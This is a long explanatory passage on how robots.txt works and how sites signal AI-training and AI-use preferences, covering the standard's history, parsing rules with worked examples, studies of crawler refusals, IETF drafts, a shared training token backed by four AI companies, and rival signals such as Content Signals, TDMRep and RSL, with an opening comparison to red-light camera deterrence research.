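Red-light cameras very probably reduce violations and replace some angle crashes with rear-end ones. Whether this saves lives seems to depend partly on the intersection. *Effectiveness and Site Selection Criteria for Red Light Camera Systems* (Ko, Geedipally and Walden, 2013) found that cameras in Texas helped at intersections with at least four crashes a year, but warned of a negative effect where there were fewer than two crashes from red-light running. *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020) reports that Gallagher accepts cameras could work where angle crashes are frequent year after year, but would rather redesign the intersection, for instance as a roundabout.

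### The chance of a penalty, its size, and respect for the rule

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offense against the expected penalty, which depends on the chance and size of the punishment. In theory, doubling the fine and doubling the chance of paying it should have about the same effect on someone who doesn't mind risk.

The chance of being caught seems to matter more than the size of the penalty. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does. Much of that research concerns crime and prison, where offenders may barely consider the years a longer sentence adds. It doesn't show that fines have no effect, or that nobody would mind a much larger one.

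Traffic cameras mainly make a ticket more certain. Gallagher and Fisher put the chance of a ticket for running a red light in front of a camera at close to 100 percent, whereas without one a police officer has to see it happen. In the year after Houston's cameras were turned off, police across the city wrote 17,282 tickets for red-light running, about as many as the 17,055 that a single intersection with cameras had produced in the program's last fiscal year.

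Drivers also have to know that the risk has changed. In Dallas, cameras issued more than 6,000 tickets per intersection on average in their first year and about 66 percent fewer in the second. Gallagher and Fisher interpret the drop as drivers learning where the cameras were.

Some people obey because they think the authority has a right to tell them what to do. The psychologist Tom Tyler called this legitimacy and studied it in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He asked 1,575 Chicago residents how often they broke everyday laws, including speeding and parking laws, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported obeying more, even after he accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their own moral view of the offense mattered even more than legitimacy.

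Tyler relied on people's accounts of their own behavior, and a person who respects the police may be less willing to admit to speeding. It is also hard to tell from a survey whether respect produces obedience or whether getting tickets makes people resent the authorities. His findings fit the interviews in which drivers said they ignored unreasonable signs, but judging a sign is different from judging the authority that put it up. A driver can respect the city government and still think it put a stop sign on the wrong corner.

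### Which findings could apply to software operators

The evidence about the chance of being caught is the most likely to apply to web crawlers. The effect depends on expecting a penalty and caring about it, which a company that runs a crawler can do, rather than on eyesight or reflexes. The severity of the penalty might matter more to a company than to a driver, because the company's lawyers can look it up in advance, while a driver facing a yellow light has only a second or two. Virginia's experience also suggests that an operator that complies only because someone is checking may stop complying when the checks stop.

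Legitimacy and reasonableness apply to the people who decide how the software behaves. An engineer who sees a good reason for a site's refusal may be more willing to honor it, just as a driver may be more willing to obey a sign at a busy cross street. Companies could also copy bad examples, especially if they think competitors are gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules. Studies of individual drivers make these effects plausible for companies, but don't show how large they would be.

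Cross traffic accounted for most of the full stops in the federal study, and it has no direct counterpart on the web, where a crawler that ignores robots.txt doesn't risk a collision. The benefits of quick recognition and longer yellow lights, as well as the extra rear-end crashes, also depend on human perception and the time a car needs to stop. Software can read a standard file reliably every time, so uniformity would instead help it by removing doubt about what the file means.

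Drivers decide at each intersection whether to obey the signal, so a camera can cut violations by 42 percent by changing some of those decisions. A crawler's operator can decide once, in code, whether to obey robots.txt on every site the crawler visits. A penalty large or certain enough to change that decision could affect millions of fetches, while a slightly weaker one might have no effect.

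## How robots.txt works and what sites put in it

Like the early American road signs, robots.txt began as an informal convention and became a formal standard only after decades of use. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed it in February 1994, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining robots.txt* (2026). Crawlers, then called robots, were overloading servers with rapid requests. Some also triggered scripts with side effects, such as recording votes.

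On June 30, 1994, robot authors and other interested people on a mailing list agreed on the text of *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994), which warned that the standard was "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, Koster told web developers in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that most robots in operation already used the method or would soon. Support was probably easier to win when one mailing list could reach most of the people who wrote robots.

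The 1994 text left a lot open, including what a robot should do if the server returned an error. In November 1996, Koster wrote a stricter draft, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (1996). In the accompanying message, *RFC, draft 1* (1996), he called it "more what I *should* have written in 1994". The draft expired in June 1997 without becoming a standard.

For the next two decades, developers wrote their own parsers, programs that read the file and work out which rules apply. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) acknowledged that developers had interpreted the protocol somewhat differently, which made it hard for site owners to write correct rules. By then, about half a billion websites relied on the file. In July 2019, Google and Koster submitted a new draft to the IETF, and Google released its own parser for others to use. The IETF published the result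 as RFC 9309 in September 2022, 28 years after Koster's proposal. For comparison, the first MUTCD came 20 years after Detroit's first stop sign.

The three versions differ on points that can change whether a crawler fetches a page:

| | 1994 text | 1996 draft | RFC 9309 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" rules | None | Yes | Yes |
| Two rules conflict | Can't happen | First matching rule wins | Longest matching path wins |
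| Server refuses access to the file (401 or 403) | Not covered | Treat the whole site as closed | Crawler may fetch anything |
| How long to keep a copy | Not covered | 7 days by default | 24 hours |

### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler first requests /robots.txt from the top level of the site. The file covers only that host, so a newspaper with a separate shop at shop.example.com needs a second file there.

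If the server redirects the request for robots.txt, the crawler should follow at least five redirects and apply the rules it finds to the original host. If the server returns an error in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing page, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the error is in the 500s, meaning the server itself has failed, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits.

The difference makes sense if a 404 means the owner posted no rules, while a broken server may have rules the crawler can't see. Florida takes the opposite approach to worn-out road signs. If a traffic rule requires a sign and drivers can't read it, the state can't enforce the rule.

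The 400s also include 401 and 403, which servers send when they refuse a visitor. If a firewall refuses a crawler's request for robots.txt, the crawler may act as if the site had no rules, even though the refusal suggests that the owner wants to restrict access. Koster's 1996 recommendation was arguably closer to what most site owners would want in this case.

A server failure closes a site to crawlers only temporarily. After a long outage, for example 30 days, Koster and colleagues say the crawler may either treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. Google has said it stops crawling for 12 hours, then uses the last good version for 30 days.

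A crawler normally shouldn't use a copy of the file more than 24 hours old. A newspaper that adds a rule in the morning may therefore still see the crawler on pages it forbids that afternoon. The crawler must also read at least the first 500 kibibytes of the file, about half a megabyte. Google stops reading there, so any rules further down have no effect on its crawlers.

The crawler then looks for the group that names it, ignoring capitalization. Each group lists one or more crawler names, called product tokens, followed by rules. If several groups name the crawler, it combines their rules. It uses the wildcard group, which has an asterisk in place of a name, only if no group names it. If the file has no wildcard group either, no rules apply.

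Finally, the crawler compares the page's address with the paths in its group. A rule matches if the address begins with the rule's path. An asterisk in a path stands for any run of characters, and a dollar sign marks the end of the address. If more than one rule matches, the crawler follows the one with the longest path. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equally long, it should follow the allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

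Suppose the newspaper wants to keep GPTBot out entirely, and to keep all other crawlers out of its paid archive except for one free folder:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot, and AdsBot-Google, which checks the pages that Google Ads link to, also visit the site. They may fetch the following:

| Crawler | /news/budget | /archive/flood | /archive/free/opening |
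|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | No | No | No |
| ClaudeBot | Yes | No | Yes |
| AdsBot-Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GPTBot has its own group, and the single rule in it covers the whole site because every path begins with a slash. GPTBot does not use the wildcard group, so the free folder is disallowed for it too.

ClaudeBot has no group of its own, so it uses the wildcard group. It may fetch the budget story because no rule in that group matches it. The story in the free folder matches both the disallow rule for "/archive/" and the allow rule for "/archive/free/". The allow rule wins because its path is longer, at 14 characters to 9. A crawler that followed the 1996 draft would apply the first matching rule, the disallow rule, and not fetch the story.

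Google has its AdsBot-Google crawler ignore wildcard groups, as Rijo notes, so it can fetch everything unless the site owner names it in robots.txt. If it followed the standard, the same rules would apply to it as to ClaudeBot.

If the newspaper meant to refuse all AI training, this file fails, because it still allows ClaudeBot to read the news. The newspaper could fix this by adding a ClaudeBot group, but that group would replace the wildcard rules for that crawler. If the group only disallowed /photos/, ClaudeBot would also be allowed to read the paid archive.

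### What owners can't express

A robots.txt rule has no field for a purpose, so the newspaper can refuse training while allowing search only if a company gives its training crawler a separate name, as OpenAI does. If another company used one crawler for both search and training, the newspaper would have to accept both or refuse both.

Owners can't set conditions in robots.txt either. The newspaper can't use it to allow crawling in return for payment, or to ask crawlers to wait until a story is a week old. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, suggest adding commands for cases like these, including one that allows only AI systems that credit their sources. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a file with payment terms, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people are trying to use as a licensing system.

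A rule also doesn't prove who is using a crawler's name or who wrote the rule. Robot developers recognized in 1994 that only a server's administrator could maintain the file, so the freelancer who took the newspaper's front-page photograph would need the administrator's help to add a rule.

A site's rules also don't apply to copies of its content elsewhere. If another site republishes the article on the school budget, that site's robots.txt governs the copy. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages and makes them available for download, is a frequent source of AI training data. The newspaper can disallow Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from now on, but it can't use robots.txt to recall pages collected last year.

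Blocking a page in robots.txt doesn't guarantee that it stays out of Google Search, because Google can still list the address if other sites link to it. An owner who wants to prevent this can put a "noindex" tag on the page, but then has to let Google fetch the page, since otherwise Google never sees the tag.

### The rise in refusals after 2023

In August 2023, OpenAI published the name GPTBot, which site owners could then refuse in robots.txt. Google added a policy token, Google-Extended, in September, which they could refuse the same way.

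Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public collections of text for training AI models. They counted a domain as restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked the crawler of at least one organization on a list of AI developers and web archives. The share of text in the three collections that came from restricted domains rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained domains, the share rose from less than 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45 percent.

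These figures may be slightly off. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that the parser behind the audit misread about 10 percent of robots.txt files. Longpre's team has since corrected the error, which is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024 and found that refusals of AI crawlers surged, then grew more slowly. By the end, 12 to 14 percent of the largest sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 8 to 10 percent of the others.

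Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. For these publishers, blocking GPTBot seems to have been at least partly a bargaining position. More than ten sites owned by Future PLC also dropped their restrictions, although the company's chief executive said it had no partnership with OpenAI. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot.

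### Which sites refuse

News organizations refuse AI crawlers far more often than most other sites, but the rate depends on the kind of news organization. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt, 60.0 percent of the 3,179 reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the 493 misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023.

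A crawler that obeys these files will find a higher proportion of misinformation sites. If GPTBot followed the rules these sites had posted by May 2025, misinformation sites would make up roughly 24 percent of the sampled sites open to it, compared with 13 percent of the whole sample. The researchers didn't examine what any AI model had trained on. Sites can also refuse crawlers without saying so in robots.txt. About a quarter of the sites in each group rejected requests that carried ClaudeBot's name, so misinformation sites are probably less open than their files suggest.

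Operators of reputable sites also pay attention to how crawlers behave. In July 2024, 26 of these sites switched from partly allowing Perplexity's crawler to disallowing it completely, a month after news reports that it had ignored robots.txt.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a current count of the crawlers that about 500 news publishers block in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. In late November 2026, most of these publishers blocked either none of the 63 crawlers that IPTC tracks (50.9 percent) or more than twenty of them (24.2 percent).

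Publishers that block AI crawlers often treat training and search differently. Among all publishers, 38.1 percent blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, while 20.0 percent blocked its search crawler and only 1.2 percent blocked Microsoft's Bingbot. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks, was blocked by 24.8 percent. It is thus not unusual for a newspaper to refuse training but allow readers' assistants, though many publishers refuse both.

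Few startups use robots.txt to block AI crawlers. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of a sample of 600 business-software and financial-technology companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator on October 7, 2026. Of the 569 sites that gave a clear result, 82.1 percent named no AI crawler, only 18 blocked a training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler. Sites that named a crawler usually didn't block it. For example, 98 files named GPTBot, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the six pages tested. The researchers run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but they released the data behind these counts.

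The share of sites that refuse GPTBot varies enormously between samples:

| Sample | Date | Refuse GPTBot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 largest websites | August 2024 | 35.7% | Rijo |
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | 52.5% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Misinformation sites | May 2025 | 4.8% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Startups | October 2026 | 1.9% | Mehri and colleagues |
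| News publishers | November 2026 | 38.1% | IPTC |

The lower IPTC figure doesn't show that news publishers have loosened their restrictions since 2025, because the two samples contain different publishers. The gap between publishers and startups is much too large for sampling to explain. The most likely explanation is that publishers sell their articles, while a startup's pages advertise something else and work better the more widely they circulate. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern by topic, with more than 14 percent of news and entertainment sites disallowing GPTBot but only 4.0 percent of shopping sites.

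### Files that don't match their owners' wishes

Many site owners never chose what their robots.txt contains. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59 percent had never heard of the file. They also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites, most of which ran on commercial hosting services. Of the eight most popular hosting options, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. Carbonmade disallowed GPTBot and CCBot for all of its customers, while ArtStation disallowed no AI crawlers. These files reflect the hosting company's decision, which may be the opposite of what the artist wants.

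Squarespace gave customers a switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 17 percent of the artists' sites it hosted had disallowed them. When Liu and colleagues tested the switch, it added ten names to robots.txt. These included "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Anthropic told Longpre and colleagues that it didn't recognize either name as its own. An artist who used the switch would reasonably have assumed that it covered Anthropic's crawler, but under the standard, rules for those two names don't apply to ClaudeBot.

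Longpre and colleagues found the same mistake on 4.5 percent of the sites in their audit, which disallowed one of the unrecognized names but not ClaudeBot. In November 2026, 34.2 percent of IPTC's publishers still blocked "anthropic-ai". Most of them probably block ClaudeBot as well, since 37.5 percent of publishers do. Letting every operator choose its own crawler names makes this mistake easy, because an outdated name in the file looks just as valid as a current one.

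Correct names don't help if parsers disagree about the rest of the file. Liu and colleagues give this example, whose author apparently wanted to shut out everyone except Google:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 5

User-agent: GoogleBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /z/
```

Sites use "Crawl-delay" to ask crawlers to pause between requests. It isn't part of the standard, and Google ignores it, but Microsoft's Bing has supported it since 2009. A parser that ignores the line reads the second asterisk and Googlebot's name as consecutive lines, so it puts both in one group with the same rules. All other crawlers then have one rule that disallows "/" and another that allows it. The rules are equally long, so the allow rule takes precedence, and every crawler can access the whole site except /z/. A parser that supports "Crawl-delay" keeps the groups separate, and only Google's crawler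 is allowed in.

Eleven of the 496 startups that returned a file served an ordinary web page at the robots.txt address. It contained no usable rules, so every crawler was free to crawl the site. Site owners also used to put "noindex" rules in robots.txt to keep pages out of search results, although the standard never included them. Google stopped following these rules in September 2019. According to Rijo, Google had found that other rules contradicted them in all but 0.001 percent of files.

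The most widespread contradiction is between robots.txt and a site's terms of service. In April 2024, about 45 percent of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, but only about 5 percent came from sites that had completely disallowed an AI crawler in robots.txt. Some mismatch is unavoidable because terms of service can include conditions that robots.txt can't express, such as a ban on commercial use. Most crawlers don't read the terms, so an operator could follow every robots.txt file exactly and still collect a great deal of text from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use.

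## Signals about AI use: the standards drafts, the shared training token and their rivals

The IETF's AI Preferences group has spent nearly two years developing a way for site owners to state what a company may do with a page after fetching it, which robots.txt doesn't let them do. The group's vocabulary draft defines the uses an owner can allow or refuse, and its attachment draft specifies where a crawler should look for the owner's choice. Neither draft is a standard yet, but Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that the group has adopted both, meaning that participants roughly agreed to pursue these approaches.

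On October 30, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a third draft, which the group hadn't considered. It covers only AI training, but it may reach most site owners first.

### The vocabulary and the dispute over "AI use"

An owner can allow or refuse each use in the vocabulary. If the owner does neither, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on how a company should treat it. One company could therefore treat an unknown preference as permission and another as refusal.

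Version 08, from September 2026, has three categories: AI training, AI use and search. AI training covers only generative models. If a company built a spam filter from the newspaper's articles and used the underlying model only for filtering, that wouldn't count as AI training, even if the model could also write text.

In the search category, a result must link to the place the item came from, and any excerpt must help users judge whether the result is relevant. Allowing search also allows the processing behind it, which can include training AI models that serve only the search application. Search overrides the other two categories where they overlap, so a newspaper that refuses training but allows search still lets a search company train a generative model on its articles, as long as the model is used only for search, for example to translate headlines in the results. Search engines probably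 need some exception of this kind, but the newspaper would have to trust the company to use the model only for search, because it couldn't check from outside.

The list of categories has changed repeatedly:

| Version | Date | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, 02 | July 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| IETF, 03 | 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
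| IETF, 07 | August 2026 | AI model training, search |
| Keller and Thomson, 08 | September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

Cooper reports that the group has made progress on defining training and has mostly settled on a provisional definition of search. Participants disagree about a broader category, which they have called AI use, grounding or inference. Inference means running a trained model to produce an output, such as an answer to a question.

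Publishers have reason to want this category, because a reader whose assistant answers a question from the newspaper's article on the school budget may never visit the site. But a category wide enough to cover every such answer could also cover an assistant's summary of an article the reader already has open. Version 08 excludes material that the user provides directly, which is meant to separate the two cases. Whether a pasted link counts as such material is unresolved, and the answer could decide whether a site's refusal applies to many of the fetches that assistants make for users.

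The group also hasn't decided whether to keep a section of version 08 about distributing trained models. Under that section, a company that distributes a model would pass on the preferences attached to its training material, or at least describe what uses are consistent with them. This could help publishers, who can't tell from their own server logs whether anyone trained on their articles.

### Attaching a preference to a page

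Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose two places for a preference. A server can send a Content-Usage header, a line of information that accompanies the page itself. A site can also put Content-Usage lines in robots.txt, with or without a path:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
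```

A crawler first checks the Allow and Disallow rules to see whether it may fetch a page. If it may, it looks for the Content-Usage line with the longest matching path. In this file, the crawler may fetch both the budget story and a press release under /press/, but the newspaper agrees to training only on the press release. The paid archive has no usage preference, because preferences apply only to pages that the crawler may fetch.

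If equally long Allow and Disallow rules match a page, a crawler may fetch it, but if two Content-Usage lines for the same path conflict over how the content may be used, the refusal applies.

The proposal also keeps the easily missed robots.txt rule that a crawler with its own group ignores the wildcard group. The newspaper would therefore have to repeat its Content-Usage lines in every group or send them as headers.

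A new preference also doesn't automatically apply to copies a crawler already has. If the newspaper adds a refusal in June, it doesn't apply to an article the crawler fetched in March until the crawler has read the new robots.txt and fetched the article again.

Small errors in writing a preference can cancel it. The vocabulary's sample format accepts only "y" and "n", so a crawler would treat "train-ai=no" as unknown, without reporting an error. An uppercase letter in a label makes the whole statement unreadable, so every preference in it becomes unknown.

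The latest attachment draft, version 04 from October 2025, expired on May 1, 2026. It cites version 04 of the vocabulary, which is now four versions out of date. An expired draft can return in a new version, and Cooper still counted this one among the group's adopted drafts in November. But *AIPREF Content-Usage*, documentation from the website-auditing company Lumar, found in August 2026 that the only deployments were the authors' own demonstrations.

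### The shared training token

Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, avoids new kinds of lines altogether. Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, proposes an ordinary robots.txt group with a policy token where the crawler's name would usually go. The newspaper could add such a group to the end of its existing file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
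Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
Disallow: /press/photos/
```

The name "__usage_ai-training" fits the existing rules for product tokens, which allow letters, underscores and hyphens. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that Google's parser discards lines it doesn't recognize, so a Content-Usage line would have no effect until Google changed the parser. The parser can already read the new group, because it looks like a group for a crawler with that name. Google would still need to write software that looks the group up and acts on it.

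For each page, a company makes two separate lookups. Anthropic would use the wildcard group to decide whether ClaudeBot may fetch a page, because ClaudeBot has no group of its own. It would then use the token's group to find the newspaper's preference on training:

| Path | May ClaudeBot fetch it? | Training preference |
|---|---|---|
| /news/budget | Yes | Against |
| /archive/flood | No | Against |
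| /archive/free/opening | Yes | Against |
| /press/awards | Yes | In favor |
| /press/photos/mayor | Yes | Against |

The budget story matches only the rule that disallows "/", so the newspaper's preference is against training. The same is true for the story in the free archive, because the rule that opens the archive is in the wildcard group, which has no bearing on training.

The press release about awards matches both "/" and "/press/". The longer rule applies, so companies may train on the press release. The mayor's photograph also matches "/press/photos/", which is longer still, so the preference for the photograph is once more against training.

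ClaudeBot is not allowed to fetch the flood story, but the training preference still covers it, which could matter if a copy arrives some other way. AdsBot-Google, for example, ignores wildcard groups, so it may fetch the story. Under the attachment draft, the story would carry no preference.

The token doesn't stop a crawler from requesting pages. As Sasson points out, a training crawler that respects it may still fetch the budget story. A site owner worried about the cost of serving crawlers would need ordinary Disallow rules or a network block.

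A wildcard group can never match the token, although ordinary crawlers fall back on that group. If the token did too, old crawling rules would be read as statements about training that publishers never made. The newspaper's wildcard group blocks most of the paid archive and leaves everything else open. If it applied to the token, the newspaper would appear to favor training on all its current news just because it wanted search engines to find that news.

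A site without a group for the token has therefore stated no preference through it. According to Kelley, this was true of every robots.txt file when the draft appeared, including files that disallow every crawler from every page. A company could still treat the missing preference as permission to train, so the token lets site owners refuse but doesn't protect those who haven't heard of it.

### How the four companies plan to apply it

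The companies announced their support on the same day, but they haven't agreed on a start date or on what else a refusal should affect.

| Company | Start | Effect of a refusal on grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date given | None announced |
| Google | Early 2027 | Also refuses grounding in Gemini, unless the site sets Google-Extended itself |
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | None, because grounding has its own setting |
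| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | None announced |

Press accounts disagree on whether Anthropic already honors the token. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that Anthropic had adopted it, but Sasson found that Anthropic had announced nothing. The best evidence is Kelley's message to the working group that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", quoted in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Support may therefore be incomplete, and Kelley gave no date for finishing it. Site owners can't yet assume that any of the four companies honors the token.

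OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* commits the company to honoring the token but promises the technical details later. OpenAI will also keep its existing crawler controls, so a site can still refuse GPTBot by name.

Google plans to treat a refusal of training as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that this applies only if the site hasn't specified Google-Extended itself. Google-Extended covers both training and some grounding, so a newspaper that uses the shared token to refuse training will also disappear from grounded answers in Google's Gemini apps. The token doesn't affect ordinary Google Search, which has a separate control for AI answers.

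Microsoft separates AI training from grounding. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, gives the example of a publisher that refuses training but still lets Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, cite its articles. Site owners will set the grounding preference page by page, and grounding is allowed by default. They can also choose DisallowExtended, which permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

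The change is riskier for sites that already refuse AI use by Microsoft through two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. These tags originally stopped search engines from showing stored copies of pages, and Microsoft later let site owners use them to limit training and AI answers too. Microsoft will stop honoring them for those purposes on March 1, 2027. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the date as February 1, but that is when Microsoft starts reading the new preferences.

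A careless site owner could lose the old protection even sooner. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard NoArchive and NoCache on all of that site's pages. If the newspaper had tagged 20,000 archive pages and then added a new preference to its sports section first, the archive tags would stop working. To ease the change, Microsoft will open a temporary grounding setting on December 15, 2026, for sites that still use the old tags that day. The setting expires on September 30, 2027.

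The same line in a file will therefore have a wider meaning at Google than at Microsoft. On roads, the Vienna Convention gives countries the least time to fix this kind of mismatch. A site owner who has read only Microsoft's explanation would have no reason to expect to lose Gemini citations.

### Objections and replies

Cooper's main complaint is that the companies left out a token for search. The vocabulary already defines search, and the same mechanism could have produced the token. Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, could then have let owners say simply that they accept search and refuse training. Cooper also points out that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, which the training token doesn't cover.

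In the post that Schwartz quotes, Google replies that owners can benefit from the training definition now while discussion of the rest of the vocabulary continues. This is a fair reason to start with the part closest to agreement, but it doesn't explain the missing search token, because search is also close to agreement. Microsoft's grounding preference partly addresses the complaint about inference, but only for Microsoft.

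Publishers have also objected to the process. SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 members in October, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. According to Abu-Fadel, SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, called it "the antithesis" of the standards process for companies to back a draft collectively before the IETF had reviewed it. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the announcement as strengthening its participation in the IETF's discussions. Cooper notes that OpenAI had participated only minimally until then, unlike the other three companies.

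Springer also reads the draft as permitting training unless a publisher opts out, although strictly a missing group expresses no preference either way. In practice, Springer is probably right about companies that train on whatever nobody has refused, and the draft does nothing to discourage them.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for online publishers, called the token "window dressing". The companies haven't promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl. This may be the most serious objection, because a company could honour the token on its own crawls and still train on someone else's copy of the same articles. A promise to check the original site's preference before using any copy would address this, but none of the four announcements is known to include one. Bannister still thought the token had some value as one more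 control among many.

Abu-Fadel also reports that ScalePost, a company that measures AI visibility, tracked about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers over 30 days, across more than 50 publisher properties. About 1.5 million of the requests, or 0.15 percent, were for robots.txt, which is up to 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler needs a fresh copy only about once a day for each host, so the percentage is low mostly because the crawlers fetch so many other pages. The figure doesn't show whether every crawler checked the file or whether the companies followed it.

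Meta has not committed to following the token, though its spokesperson, Andy Stone, wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

### What the rivals add

Several other signals already cover things that the token leaves out. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. They let a site answer yes or no to search, to AI training and to "ai-input", which covers grounding and similar uses. A typical line looks like this:

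```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare also supplies explanatory text for the file, stating that any refusal is a reservation of rights under EU copyright law. The Internet-Draft *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) presented the categories to the IETF but was due to expire in April 2026.

Cloudflare's format is close enough to Content-Usage to cause mistakes. Cloudflare writes "ai-train=no" where the IETF's group writes "train-ai=n". A site owner who copied Cloudflare's wording into a Content-Usage line would express no preference, because software for that format ignores labels it doesn't recognize.

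The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), another body that develops web standards. TDM stands for text and data mining, the term in EU law for automated analysis of large amounts of material. Owners can put the signal in a separate file, a header or the page itself. Its main addition is a link to a policy where a company can find license terms and whom to contact. But it has a single switch for all text and data mining, so the newspaper couldn't use that switch to refuse generative training while accepting other kinds of analysis.

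Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers set a price for using their content. A line in robots.txt points to a license file, where software can read whether a use is free, requires credit or costs money. A publisher could charge each time a company crawls a page, or each time an AI system uses it in an answer. This is closer than the token to what many publishers want, because refusing permission earns them nothing if the company uses other sources instead.

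Publishers who post a price also need buyers. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo became the first company to take a license from the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search. The deal shows that at least one company will pay through a collective, but not that a company would pay because its crawler found a license file.

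In 2023 the startup Spawning proposed ai.txt, a file designed for software to check when it downloads media for AI training. Many image collections for training consist of links, and whoever trains a model downloads the images later, so an owner could refuse even after the links had entered a collection. Owners can also set different permissions for images, audio, text and other types of file.

Embedded metadata puts the preference inside the file. The freelancer whose photograph appears on the newspaper's front page could use a field in IPTC's photo metadata standard to record a refusal before sending the image. Illyes and Thomson expect embedding to be effective because the preference stays with the content, but each file format may need its own method, and plain text has no standard place for a preference. Some websites also strip metadata from the images they publish.

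Illyes and Thomson also mention a registry, a database that would store owners' preferences with a way to recognize each work. Companies could then find the owner's choice even for a copy on another site. A registry might help with material that loses its metadata, but companies would have to consult it and trust its ownership records.

The best-known adoption figures are counts of sites that publish a signal or organizations that endorse it. When Cloudflare launched Content Signals, it said it would add them to the robots.txt files it managed for more than 3.8 million domains. Cloudflare chose the values, which allowed search, refused training and left grounding blank. RSL's organizers counted more than 1,500 supporting organizations when they released version 1.0 in December 2025.

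These figures are hard to compare, since one counts domains and the other organizations. Neither measures how many AI companies act on the signal. By contrast, four large readers committed to the shared token on a day when, by Kelley's account, no site had yet published it. Lumar lists Content Signals and ai.txt as outside the path to becoming an internet standard, but a signal can matter without being on that path if readers commit to it.

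### When signals conflict

A site that uses several signals can easily contradict itself. Suppose the newspaper refuses training through the shared token but wants citations in Gemini's answers, so it allows Google-Extended. It also still has a line allowing GPTBot, left over from a license with OpenAI that has since ended:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
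User-agent: GPTBot
Allow: /
```

Keller and Thomson recommend a simple rule for conflicting preferences, unless the reader has some other way to resolve them. If any statement refuses a use, the answer is refusal. By this rule, nobody should train on the newspaper's articles. Once the companies support the token, however, the results could differ:

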